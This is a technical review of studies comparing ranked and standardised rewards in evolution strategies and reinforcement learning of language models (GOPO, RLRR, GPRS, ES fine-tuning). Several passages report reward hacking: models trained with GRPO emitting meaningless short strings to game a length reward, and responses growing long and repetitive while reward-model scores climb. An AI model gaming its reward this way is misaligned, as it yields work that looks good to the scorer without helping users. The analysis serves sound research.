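The closer two policies are in performance, the more episodes it takes to compare them. The main experiment used seven policies per generation, at most 100 episodes per policy, and an overall error probability of 0.2. The basic procedure divides that probability by $7^2 \times 100$ to allow for repeated checks. If the observed win rate is 90%, the comparison takes about 34 episodes per policy. At 75% it takes 87, and at 60% it takes 540, well over the limit of 100. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tightened the procedure somewhat, but near-ties still need the most episodes. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, score each response once and give near-ties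 full rank weights.

In tests on artificial data, the preference-based race usually needed fewer samples to match or exceed the accuracy of the value-based one. Part of this advantage may come from the bounds, because intervals for averages widen with the assumed range of the scores. That range was 8 in the test with normal distributions, while the value of a comparison always lies between 0 and 1.

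The main experiment simulated cancer treatment. A policy chose the dose each month for six months, based on tumour size and toxicity. An episode in which the patient survived ranked higher than one in which the patient died. If both patients survived, an episode ranked higher only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. After 10,000 training episodes, no competing method achieved both smaller tumours and lower toxicity.

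In a second version with a lower risk of death, the preference-based methods achieved the best survival rates, although their total numerical reward was no better than that of random or constant doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues took this as a sign that the numerical reward misrepresented the real goal. The comparison rule put survival first, while the reward gave death a fixed penalty of 60, so the two defined different goals. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the right comparison than for discarding the sizes of accurate scores. It also did not test inconsistent human judgments, because a fixed rule made every comparison.

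### Optimisation with a ranking oracle

A race makes each ranking more reliable but does not show how quickly the whole search improves. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, proved such a result for a simpler algorithm that relies on a ranking oracle, meaning a person or program that can sort a set of candidates. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\xi_i$ to the current point to make $m$ candidates, obtains their order, and moves in the direction

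$$g = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i \text{ beats } j}(\xi_i - \xi_j),$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the ranking decides. In a full ranking, the $k$-th best candidate wins $m-k$ pairs and loses $k-1$, so its total weight is $(m+1-2k)/P$. For eight candidates the weights run in equal steps from $0.25$ to $-0.25$. Averaging over pairwise comparisons thus leads to the same linear ranks that OpenAI and Choi and colleagues use, apart from scale.

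The proof assumes that the ranking has no errors and that the fitness function $f$ is smooth and bounded above. In $d$ dimensions, the expected norm of the smallest gradient found in $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$. A small gradient means the search has reached a nearly flat point, which need not be the best one. The bound also depends on how sharply $f$ can curve, so an increasing transformation of $f$ changes the bound but not the algorithm's path.

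The main step of the proof shows that the average update points uphill, apart from an error proportional to $\sigma$. To obtain the $\sqrt{d/T}$ rate, $\sigma$ must shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. But when $\sigma$ is too small, the candidates look almost identical and people cannot rank them reliably. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest $\sigma$ at which people can still see differences, so some of the error remains.

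In their tests, fully ranking 10 candidates worked better than picking the best of 100, even though the ranking gives 45 pairwise comparisons and the pick gives 99. All 99 involve the same winner, so the winner's random noise does not average out.

On two 100-dimensional test functions and three simulated robots, the ranking algorithm did about as well as a similar method that used the fitness values. It still did about as well when Tang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the values on the test functions. This is direct evidence that the order of the candidates can be nearly as useful as their fitness values, at least when the noise does not favour particular candidates.

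Tang and colleagues tested human rankings with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They kept the model fixed and optimised the 576 random numbers from which it produced an image. In each round a person saw six images and either ranked the best of them or picked a single winner. After 10 to 20 rounds, the examples had more realistic hands and included a glass of orange juice that was missing from the original image.

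Tang and colleagues then ran the same algorithm for 50 rounds with rankings from CLIP, a trained model that scores how well an image matches a text. Some of the resulting images were worse than the originals. Only the source of the rankings and the number of rounds differed, so using ranks did not protect the search from a poor scorer. But the evidence is weak, because they ranked the images themselves, showed selected examples and did no blind evaluation.

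### When the reward model stays frozen

The CLIP experiment resembles much reward-model training, where developers train a scorer once, freeze it, and let the optimiser move away from the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this can fail even with unlimited data. If the reward model cannot represent people's preferences everywhere, training finds the best fit for the initial policy's responses. That fit is generally no longer the best after the policy changes, so the estimated policy gradient becomes systematically wrong.

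Choi and colleagues mention that reward magnitudes are sensitive to such shifts, but their order is too. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. A reward model that learned a straight-line relationship between length and reward from answers of 100 to 300 words would rank those answers correctly. Once the policy's answers exceed 300 words, the model would rank every pair in the wrong order, and training on either ranks or standardised rewards would keep making the answers longer.

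The surrogate method of 2012 would detect this failure at its next check. Developers could run a similar check by asking people to compare pairs of responses from the current policy. About 400 independent comparisons would estimate the reward model's error rate to within 5 percentage points. However, people disagree about which response is better. If they prefer the better response only 73% of the time, even a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong in 27% of comparisons.

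A bad surrogate also does less damage than a bad reward model. In the experiments of Loshchilov and colleagues, a run succeeded only when the true fitness reached a target, so a misleading surrogate could waste evaluations but not make a poor solution count as a success. Training against a frozen reward model has no such safeguard unless people evaluate the policy separately.

### Refreshing the reward model

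By 2011, researchers were collecting human judgments during training. In *Preference-based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the algorithm updates its estimate of policy quality before proposing the next policy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies a similar cycle to language models, with a simulator choosing between responses. Each new batch of choices updates the reward model, which then guides the policy update. This worked better than training on a fixed set of preferences, but fresh comparisons alone did not keep training stable. Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches, and preventing this without lowering the learning rate required changing the policy update.

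In an advertising application, *LLM-Auction* (2025) collects feedback from users of the current language model, updates the reward model, and then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. It treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and counts another response as a loser only if it trails by more than a set margin. The method therefore uses the order of the scores, but it also uses the gaps between them to exclude near-ties.

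Other methods try to make it easier to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model that writes critiques, and updates the scorer of those critiques before each policy update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's current internal states into the reward model and trains only a small added component. Those states contain information about how the policy has changed, but not about what people think of its new responses, so they cannot fully replace new human judgments.

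Updating a reward model can change the scale of its scores. This affects neither ranks nor standardised rewards, provided that the same version scores every response in a group. Regular updates therefore give developers little additional reason to prefer ranks.

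## Experiments with ranked and standardised rewards in language models

Since 2025, three teams have trained language models on ranked reward-model scores and compared them with models trained on standardised scores. The ranked models usually did better, mostly by small margins. But in two of the three sets of experiments, ranking also changed the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, so discarding the gaps between scores may not explain the whole improvement. Evolution strategies that act directly on a language model's weights provide less evidence, because the recent ones standardise their rewards and don't test ranks.

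### Win rates under linear ranks

Choi and colleagues call their method Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, or GOPO. The advantages it assigns run in equal steps from 2 to $-2$, four times the linear ranks that OpenAI used in 2017. They cite neither CMA-ES nor natural evolution strategies, but they do cite the preference-based race of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, which runs on CMA-ES.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts and to continue chat conversations, with groups of eight responses. GPT-5 then compared a response from the ranked model with one from a GRPO model trained for the same number of steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won on most of them won the comparison. The order of the two responses was random.

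The table gives the ranked model's win rate, averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the lowest and highest single results in brackets.

| Model size | Summarisation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.51 (0.47–0.57) |
| 4 billion | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) |
| 8 billion | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |

Ranking won on average in all six settings, but roughly one in eight individual results was below 0.5. This contradicts Choi and colleagues' claim that the ranked model is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops.

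The confidence intervals come from generating responses with several random seeds, so they describe the uncertainty in comparing two trained models, not how much the result would change if both models were retrained. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same training run, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

Five of the six settings used the same reward model, a version of Skywork built on Qwen3-8B. The sixth, chat with the smallest model, used QRM, which is built on a Llama model. The ranked model was barely ahead in that setting. One setting isn't enough to tell whether the reward model was the reason, but there is little evidence that ranking helps with other reward models.

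A third task, following instructions, was scored without a learned judge. Choi and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a general instruction dataset and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a limit on length. The ranked model reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints. However, the comparison uses each method's best checkpoint on IFEval itself, which favours the method whose scores happen to fluctuate more luckily. IFEval also tests whether a response obeys its constraints, which is a weak measure of the response's quality.

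### Faster training and faster drift

Choi and colleagues also report that models trained with ranked rewards reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. In 200-step runs, the 8-billion-parameter model reached it at step 100 for summarisation and step 125 for chat. When GPT-5 compared these checkpoints with the final GRPO models, the ranked models won 52% and 53% of the time.

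Validation reward is the average score that the training reward model gives to responses to unseen prompts. It is weak evidence of quality, because training raises this score whether or not the responses improve. Ranking still raised the average raw score faster than GRPO did, even though linear ranks optimise a win rate, which can rise while the average score falls.

The ranked models also moved away from their starting points faster. Choi and colleagues trained each larger ranked model until its KL divergence from its starting point matched what the smallest model had reached after 500 steps. They stopped the corresponding GRPO model at the same step, when it had moved less, so the two methods were not compared at equal KL divergence.

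Comparing the halfway ranked checkpoint with the final GRPO model probably matches KL divergence more closely than comparing the two at equal steps. On summarisation with the largest model, the ranked model's win rate averaged 0.57 at equal steps but was only 0.52 in this comparison. Much of its advantage at equal steps may therefore come from having moved further along a similar path.

The 4-billion-parameter model's results on summarisation fit this explanation. Its win rate averaged 0.56 over the first four checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three, as one would expect if GRPO eventually caught up. But speed alone does not explain all the results, because the 8-billion-parameter model kept its lead on the same task, and the 4-billion-parameter model's lead on chat grew during training.

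It is also unclear why ranked training was faster. In groups of eight, ranked advantages are typically 1.31 times as large as standardised ones, which weakens the relative KL penalty by up to about a quarter. This change seems too small to halve the number of steps, unless the penalty was slowing training considerably. Ranking also redistributes weight within each group, which could help if a few extreme scores were dominating GRPO's updates. Two runs would help separate these explanations: GRPO with a KL coefficient about a quarter lower, and ranked training with its advantages scaled down to a variance of 1.

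### Ranking old scores and training a new ranker

Niu and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem of scale. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), turns the ranks into rewards between 0 and 1 and passes them to GRPO, which standardises them as usual. The ranked and unranked runs therefore have advantages of equal variance. Their objective also has no KL term, so ranking cannot have changed the strength of a penalty.

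One experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on writing tasks and then trained by reinforcement learning with groups of eight responses. The model was tested on WritingBench and scored by the benchmark's own critic model. Its score before reinforcement learning was 70.90.

| Source of the reward | Scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
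| New ranking model | – | 81.33 |

The first two rows come closest to a direct test of ranking, because in each row both columns use the same reward model and differ only in how its scores are treated. Ranks added 0.76 points with Skywork and 1.59 with URM, and the score rose in all six writing domains both times. These gains are small on the benchmark's scale, but they increased the improvement over the starting model by 38% and 72%. Niu and colleagues give no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller gain in particular could be due to chance.

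The much larger improvement in the last row came from a new scorer. Niu and colleagues trained a language model to read four responses together and rank them. They argue that a scorer that reads each response alone lacks the context to compare them. Switching from URM's scores to the new ranker raised the result by 8.21 points, and converting URM's scores to ranks accounts for only 1.59 of those points.

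The new ranker outperformed Skywork even when neither was used for training. Niu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used each scorer to select the best one, and the ranker consistently selected better writing. Selecting a response doesn't involve computing advantages, so the improvement came from better judgements, not from how an update weighted them.

It is less clear why the ranker judged better. It learned from a dataset that Niu and colleagues built from the responses of models of different sizes to 10,000 prompts, while the two older reward models had different training data. The results do not include a conventional reward model trained on the new dataset, which would show whether reading responses together matters. The ranker and the benchmark's critic might also both favour particular features, such as more elaborate prose, and no human readers checked the improvement.

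The ranker also requires a group of eight responses to be split into two sets of four, and it never compares responses from different sets directly. If the four best responses all land in the same set, the ranker puts one of them last in that set.

### Gains from a random order

Niu and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and logic problems, where a program can check the answer. Here the purpose of ranking is instead to provide a training signal when all eight answers to a prompt are right or all are wrong. Without ranking, GRPO's advantages for such a group are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% during training.

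One experiment replaced the trained ranker with a rule that placed correct answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each group at random. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the trained ranker. About 70% of the trained ranker's improvement over GRPO therefore required no information about which correct answer was better.

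A random order should only add noise, so something else must have helped. A likely cause is a rule that no correct answer may receive an advantage below $-0.001$ and no wrong answer one above $0.001$. In a group of eight correct answers, the upper half of the ranking keeps its positive advantages, while the lower half is raised to almost zero. If the order is random, each answer's advantage then averages about 0.45.

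By the log-derivative identity, giving every answer in an all-correct group the same positive advantage raises the probability that all eight answers are correct, and giving every answer in an all-wrong group the same negative advantage lowers the probability that all eight are wrong. Both effects push the model toward correct answers, however the ranker orders them. The same rule without ranking, such as a fixed advantage of 0.45 for every answer in an all-correct group, might work as well.

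Results for other group sizes partly support this explanation.

| Group size | GRPO | RLRR | Chance that all answers are correct at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 41% |
| 8 | 54.3 | 55.3 | 17% |
| 16 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 3% |

The two middle columns give average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The benefit of RLRR disappears with groups of 16, where unanimous groups are less common. Niu and colleagues also attribute this to GRPO's better use of its samples. If so, the benefit should be largest in groups of four, but it was only 0.4 points there. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

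These experiments provide evidence about how to use groups whose responses all receive the same reward, so they have little bearing on reward-model scores, which are rarely tied. In the study's measurements, a conventional reward model gave every group a training signal, while an answer checker did so for only 48% of groups.

### Preference shares and a stronger KL penalty

The earliest of the three studies is by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*. Their method, GPRS, gives each response a reward equal to the share of its group that it matches or beats, counting itself. It then subtracts the group's average. In a group of four with no ties, the shares are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the advantages are

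$$0.375,\quad 0.125,\quad -0.125,\quad -0.375.$$

These are also linear ranks, and they differ from those of Choi and colleagues only in scale. In a group of four, the advantages under Choi and colleagues' method would be 5.3 times as large.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model with the fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. REINFORCE++ standardises rewards over a whole batch of prompts.

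| Task and model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama3-8B | 51.1 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 65.6 | 57.6 | 66.5 |
| Dialogue, Llama3-8B | 65.4 | 55.1 | 65.7 |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 55.5 | 56.0 | 64.3 |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 percentage points, far more than ranking gained in the other two studies. It is harder to attribute this gain to ranking because REINFORCE++, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, came within a point of GPRS in two of the four settings. In those settings, GRPO's use of gap sizes cannot by itself explain its poor result.

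Another possible explanation is the scale of the advantages. In groups of four, GPRS advantages have a root mean square of 0.28, compared with 1 for standardised rewards. All the methods used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Because Zhu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, the smaller advantages did not by themselves slow training, but they gave the KL penalty about 3.6 times as much weight relative to the reward. GPRS therefore resembles GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.18.

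A stronger penalty could produce several of the reported benefits. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO and REINFORCE++ drove up the reward model's scores while the Llama model's responses grew excessively long and repetitive, whereas GPRS training remained stable. Ranks may be harder to exploit, or the stronger penalty may have kept the model closer to its starting point.

The same ambiguity affects the test with reward models of different sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GRPO's win rate varied considerably with the size of the reward model, while GPRS's varied little. But any method that stays closer to the starting model depends less on the quality of the reward model.

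An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the model trained with GPRS stayed close to the reference model. Standard GPRS rewards a response for beating samples from the current model. They also tried a variant that estimates how often the response would beat samples from the fixed reference model, by weighting each comparison by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the ratio of the opposing sample's probabilities under the reference and current models. In theory this is a better objective, because a model that keeps beating its latest predecessor need not improve against a fixed opponent. They proved that, with unlimited samples and no KL penalty, the variant never lowers the model's win rate against the reference model.

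The two versions performed almost equally on dialogue, with average win rates of 65.4% for the variant and 65.0% for standard GPRS. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the current model near the reference model, so the ratios stayed near 1. If so, the penalty was strong enough to affect the comparison with GRPO too.

The GRPO baseline also shows signs of poor training. In one published example, a user asks when to visit Hawaii, and the GRPO model explains how shops process card payments. One selected example is weak evidence, but the model's win rates against the starting model were also only 52.5% to 57.6%, so GRPO may have needed a different KL coefficient or fewer training steps.

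On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, GPRS averaged 47.4% and GRPO 47.0%. GPRS handles ties unusually, rewarding each answer with the share of the group that it matches or beats. A correct answer therefore always gets 1, and a wrong answer gets the share of answers that are wrong. The gap between these rewards equals the group's success rate, which is 0.125 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.875 when seven are, so GPRS gives less weight to hard prompts. Averaging the ranks of tied answers would make the gap the same for every group with both right and wrong answers.

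### What the three comparisons held constant

The table brings together the main differences between the experiments on reward-model scores.

| | Choi and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Typical size of ranked advantages (standardised = 1) | 1.31 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Relative KL penalty under ranking | weaker | none in the objective | about 3.6 times stronger |
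| Compared at equal KL divergence | no | no | no |
| Judge | GPT-5 | WritingBench's critic | GPT-4o-mini |

All three studies used a judge that was a different model from the reward model that guided training, so a higher score from the judge does not just reflect exploiting the reward model. But language models can share biases, and if both the reward model and the judge favour long or confident responses, a model that exploits this preference more quickly will win more comparisons. Human judgements of a sample of responses would help to rule this out.

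Niu and colleagues provide the most direct support for ranks, because they changed only the shape of the advantages. They also found the smallest benefit, although they measured it in benchmark points, which are not directly comparable with win rates. The larger gains of Zhu and colleagues came with the largest change in the KL penalty. Ranking probably helps a little in small groups, but its effect could range from almost nothing to several percentage points of win rate.

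None of the three studies isolates the reason for an improvement. Clipping each score, or limiting each standardised advantage to a range such as $-1.5$ to $1.5$, would also limit the effect of outliers, while keeping some information about the gaps between scores. If clipping worked as well as ranking, the improvement would probably come from robustness to outliers. If ranking worked better, the smaller gaps between ordinary scores might be misleading too.

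Researchers are also beginning to train language models with other order-based methods. *Follow the Winners* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method, a relative of evolution strategies that refits its search distribution to the best fraction of the candidates. It criticises GRPO's update as "sensitive to its scale", meaning the scale of the returns. However, standardising already removes that scale within a group. GRPO is still sensitive to the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, and selecting the best fraction removes that sensitivity.

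### Standardised fitness in evolution strategies for language models

Qiu and colleagues, whose evolution strategy perturbs a language model's weights, standardised the rewards of their 30 perturbed models instead of ranking them. The choice probably matters little in that setting, because each model's fitness is an average over many problems, which tends to smooth out extreme values. If the 30 fitness values are normally distributed, their standardised values have a correlation of about 0.97 with linear ranks. Random perturbations of billions of weights are almost perpendicular, so the updates produced by the two methods would be only about 14 degrees apart.

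In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues separated the effect of shaping from that of the optimiser. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. Under GRPO, the model sometimes exploited this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL coefficient was 0 or 0.01. Under the evolution strategy it did not, even without a KL penalty. Across four runs, one evolution-strategy setting reached an average reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO setting that avoided exploitation.

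Both methods standardised their rewards, so the difference cannot come from shaping. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy is less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because it favours regions of the weight space where many nearby models score well, and an exploit that works for one set of weights may fail for nearby ones. They have not tested this explanation directly.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, kept the standardised rewards and changed what each perturbed model's fitness measures. Their method tracks how often perturbed models have solved each problem. If the running average for a problem is $\bar p$, the problem receives the weight

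$$c + e^{-\kappa \bar p},$$

with positive constants $c$ and $\kappa$, so rarely solved problems count for more. Two perturbed models that solve equally many problems can then differ in fitness. The method also brings back problems that the current population can solve only occasionally.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, the average accuracy over five models was 73.5%, compared with 72.1% for the standard evolution strategy and 73.3% for GRPO. Weighting the problems can change the order of the candidates, so it would affect a rank-based update too. The team also reports gains over the standard strategy in instruction tuning with a learned reward model. The instruction-tuning experiment is the closest of these evolution-strategy experiments to reward-model training, but it does not compare ranks with standardised scores.

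### When the population is only two pairs

Standardising has failed badly in very small populations. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, set out to explain why some evolution strategies train language models with a single pair of perturbed copies while Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. Like OpenAI's method, their algorithm tests each noise vector $\epsilon_i$ in a mirrored pair. It then records the difference in accuracy,

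$$A_i = R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i) - R(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i),$$

and moves the weights along the sum of $A_i\epsilon_i$. A population of two in their notation means two such pairs, or four copies.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained on GSM8K and on TREC, a question-classification task, with three random seeds each. When the algorithm standardised the two differences, accuracy fell toward zero in all six combinations of model and task. With raw differences, accuracy improved in five combinations and stayed at its initial level in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

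Standardising two unequal values always gives $+1$ and $-1$, as in GRPO with groups of two. Ranking them gives the same values up to a constant factor, so ranking the two differences would fail in the same way if the learning rate were adjusted to match.

There are two separate problems. Suppose each copy answers 16 questions, and the copies in the first pair get 10 and 7 right while those in the second get 9 and 8. Both perturbations helped, the first more than the second. The table shows the weight each rule gives to the two directions.

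| Treatment | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw differences | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Standardised differences | 1 | −1 |
| Ranked differences | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All four copies ranked, then subtracted | 1 | 0.333 |

Standardising or ranking the differences moves the weights away from the second direction, even though that direction improved accuracy. The mistake is centring the differences. A difference within a mirrored pair already has a natural zero, where both copies do equally well, and subtracting the average difference moves it.

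OpenAI's method avoids this error by ranking all the copies before subtracting, as in the last row, so both directions keep their positive sign. The order of operations therefore matters as much as the choice between ranks and standardised scores. Cho and Han did not test any form of ranking.

The other problem is that standardising stops the update from shrinking when the copies perform almost equally, as it would with raw differences. A gap of one question in 16 therefore changes the model's weights as much as a gap of ten. Ranking all four copies doesn't solve this problem, because the weight given to each rank is also fixed.

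Cho and Han attribute the collapse to this loss of scale, but their experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation, that the standardised updates were too large. The accuracy and correlation they measured for the 1.5-billion-parameter model imply a typical raw difference of about 0.13. Standardising replaces it with 1, or with 0.71 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by one less than the number of pairs. Both versions used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, so the standardised updates were at first about five to seven times as large.

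The collapse may therefore be partly due to steps that were too large. Larger populations were more stable under standardising, which fits either explanation. Averaging over more pairs improves the direction of the update, but it also shortens the random part, which is a quarter as long with 32 pairs as with two. Running the standardised version with two pairs and a learning rate about seven times lower would help separate the effects.

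### Ties between perturbed models

Cho and Han also examined whether small populations fail because the copies tie. Accuracy on a small batch can take only a few values, so both copies in a pair often get the same number of questions right. For a batch of $B$ questions and a model with accuracy $p$, they derived the approximate probability of a tie,

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}},$$

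where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two copies' answers: how strongly they tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Larger batches make ties rarer, and copies that behave alike make them more common.

In 12 tests with 200 pairs each, the formula was off by 0.02 on average. With a batch of 16, 19% of pairs tied for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both pairs in a population of two would therefore tie in only about 4% of steps, too rarely to explain the collapse. With a batch of four, almost half of the pairs tied for the 7-billion-parameter model.

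A tied pair contains no evidence about its direction, and a raw difference of zero correctly leaves it out of the update. Standardising can put it back. If four pairs have differences of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the standardised values are

$$-0.90,\quad -0.90,\quad 0.30,\quad 1.51.$$

The update now moves strongly away from two directions that the algorithm has learned nothing about. Ranking the differences and averaging the ties has the same effect, with weights of $-0.33$, $-0.33$, $0.17$ and $0.50$. Ranking all the individual copies would give the tied pairs zero weight if the code averaged ties. However, OpenAI's code breaks ties arbitrarily, so it would give them weights of random sign.

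Cho and Han suggest dividing by the standard deviation only when it exceeds a minimum value, but have not tested this. The minimum would let updates shrink when all the differences are small, but tied pairs would still receive negative weights unless the algorithm also stopped subtracting the mean. For mirrored pairs, dividing the raw differences by their root mean square, again with a minimum, would control the scale and give tied pairs a weight of zero.

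GRPO with two responses per prompt is less vulnerable to these problems. Two independent responses have no natural zero between them, so subtracting their mean is a reasonable way to compare them. Each training step also combines many prompts (128 in Choi and colleagues' experiments), so errors on individual prompts partly cancel. An evolution strategy with two pairs combines only two directions, however many questions it uses to score them.
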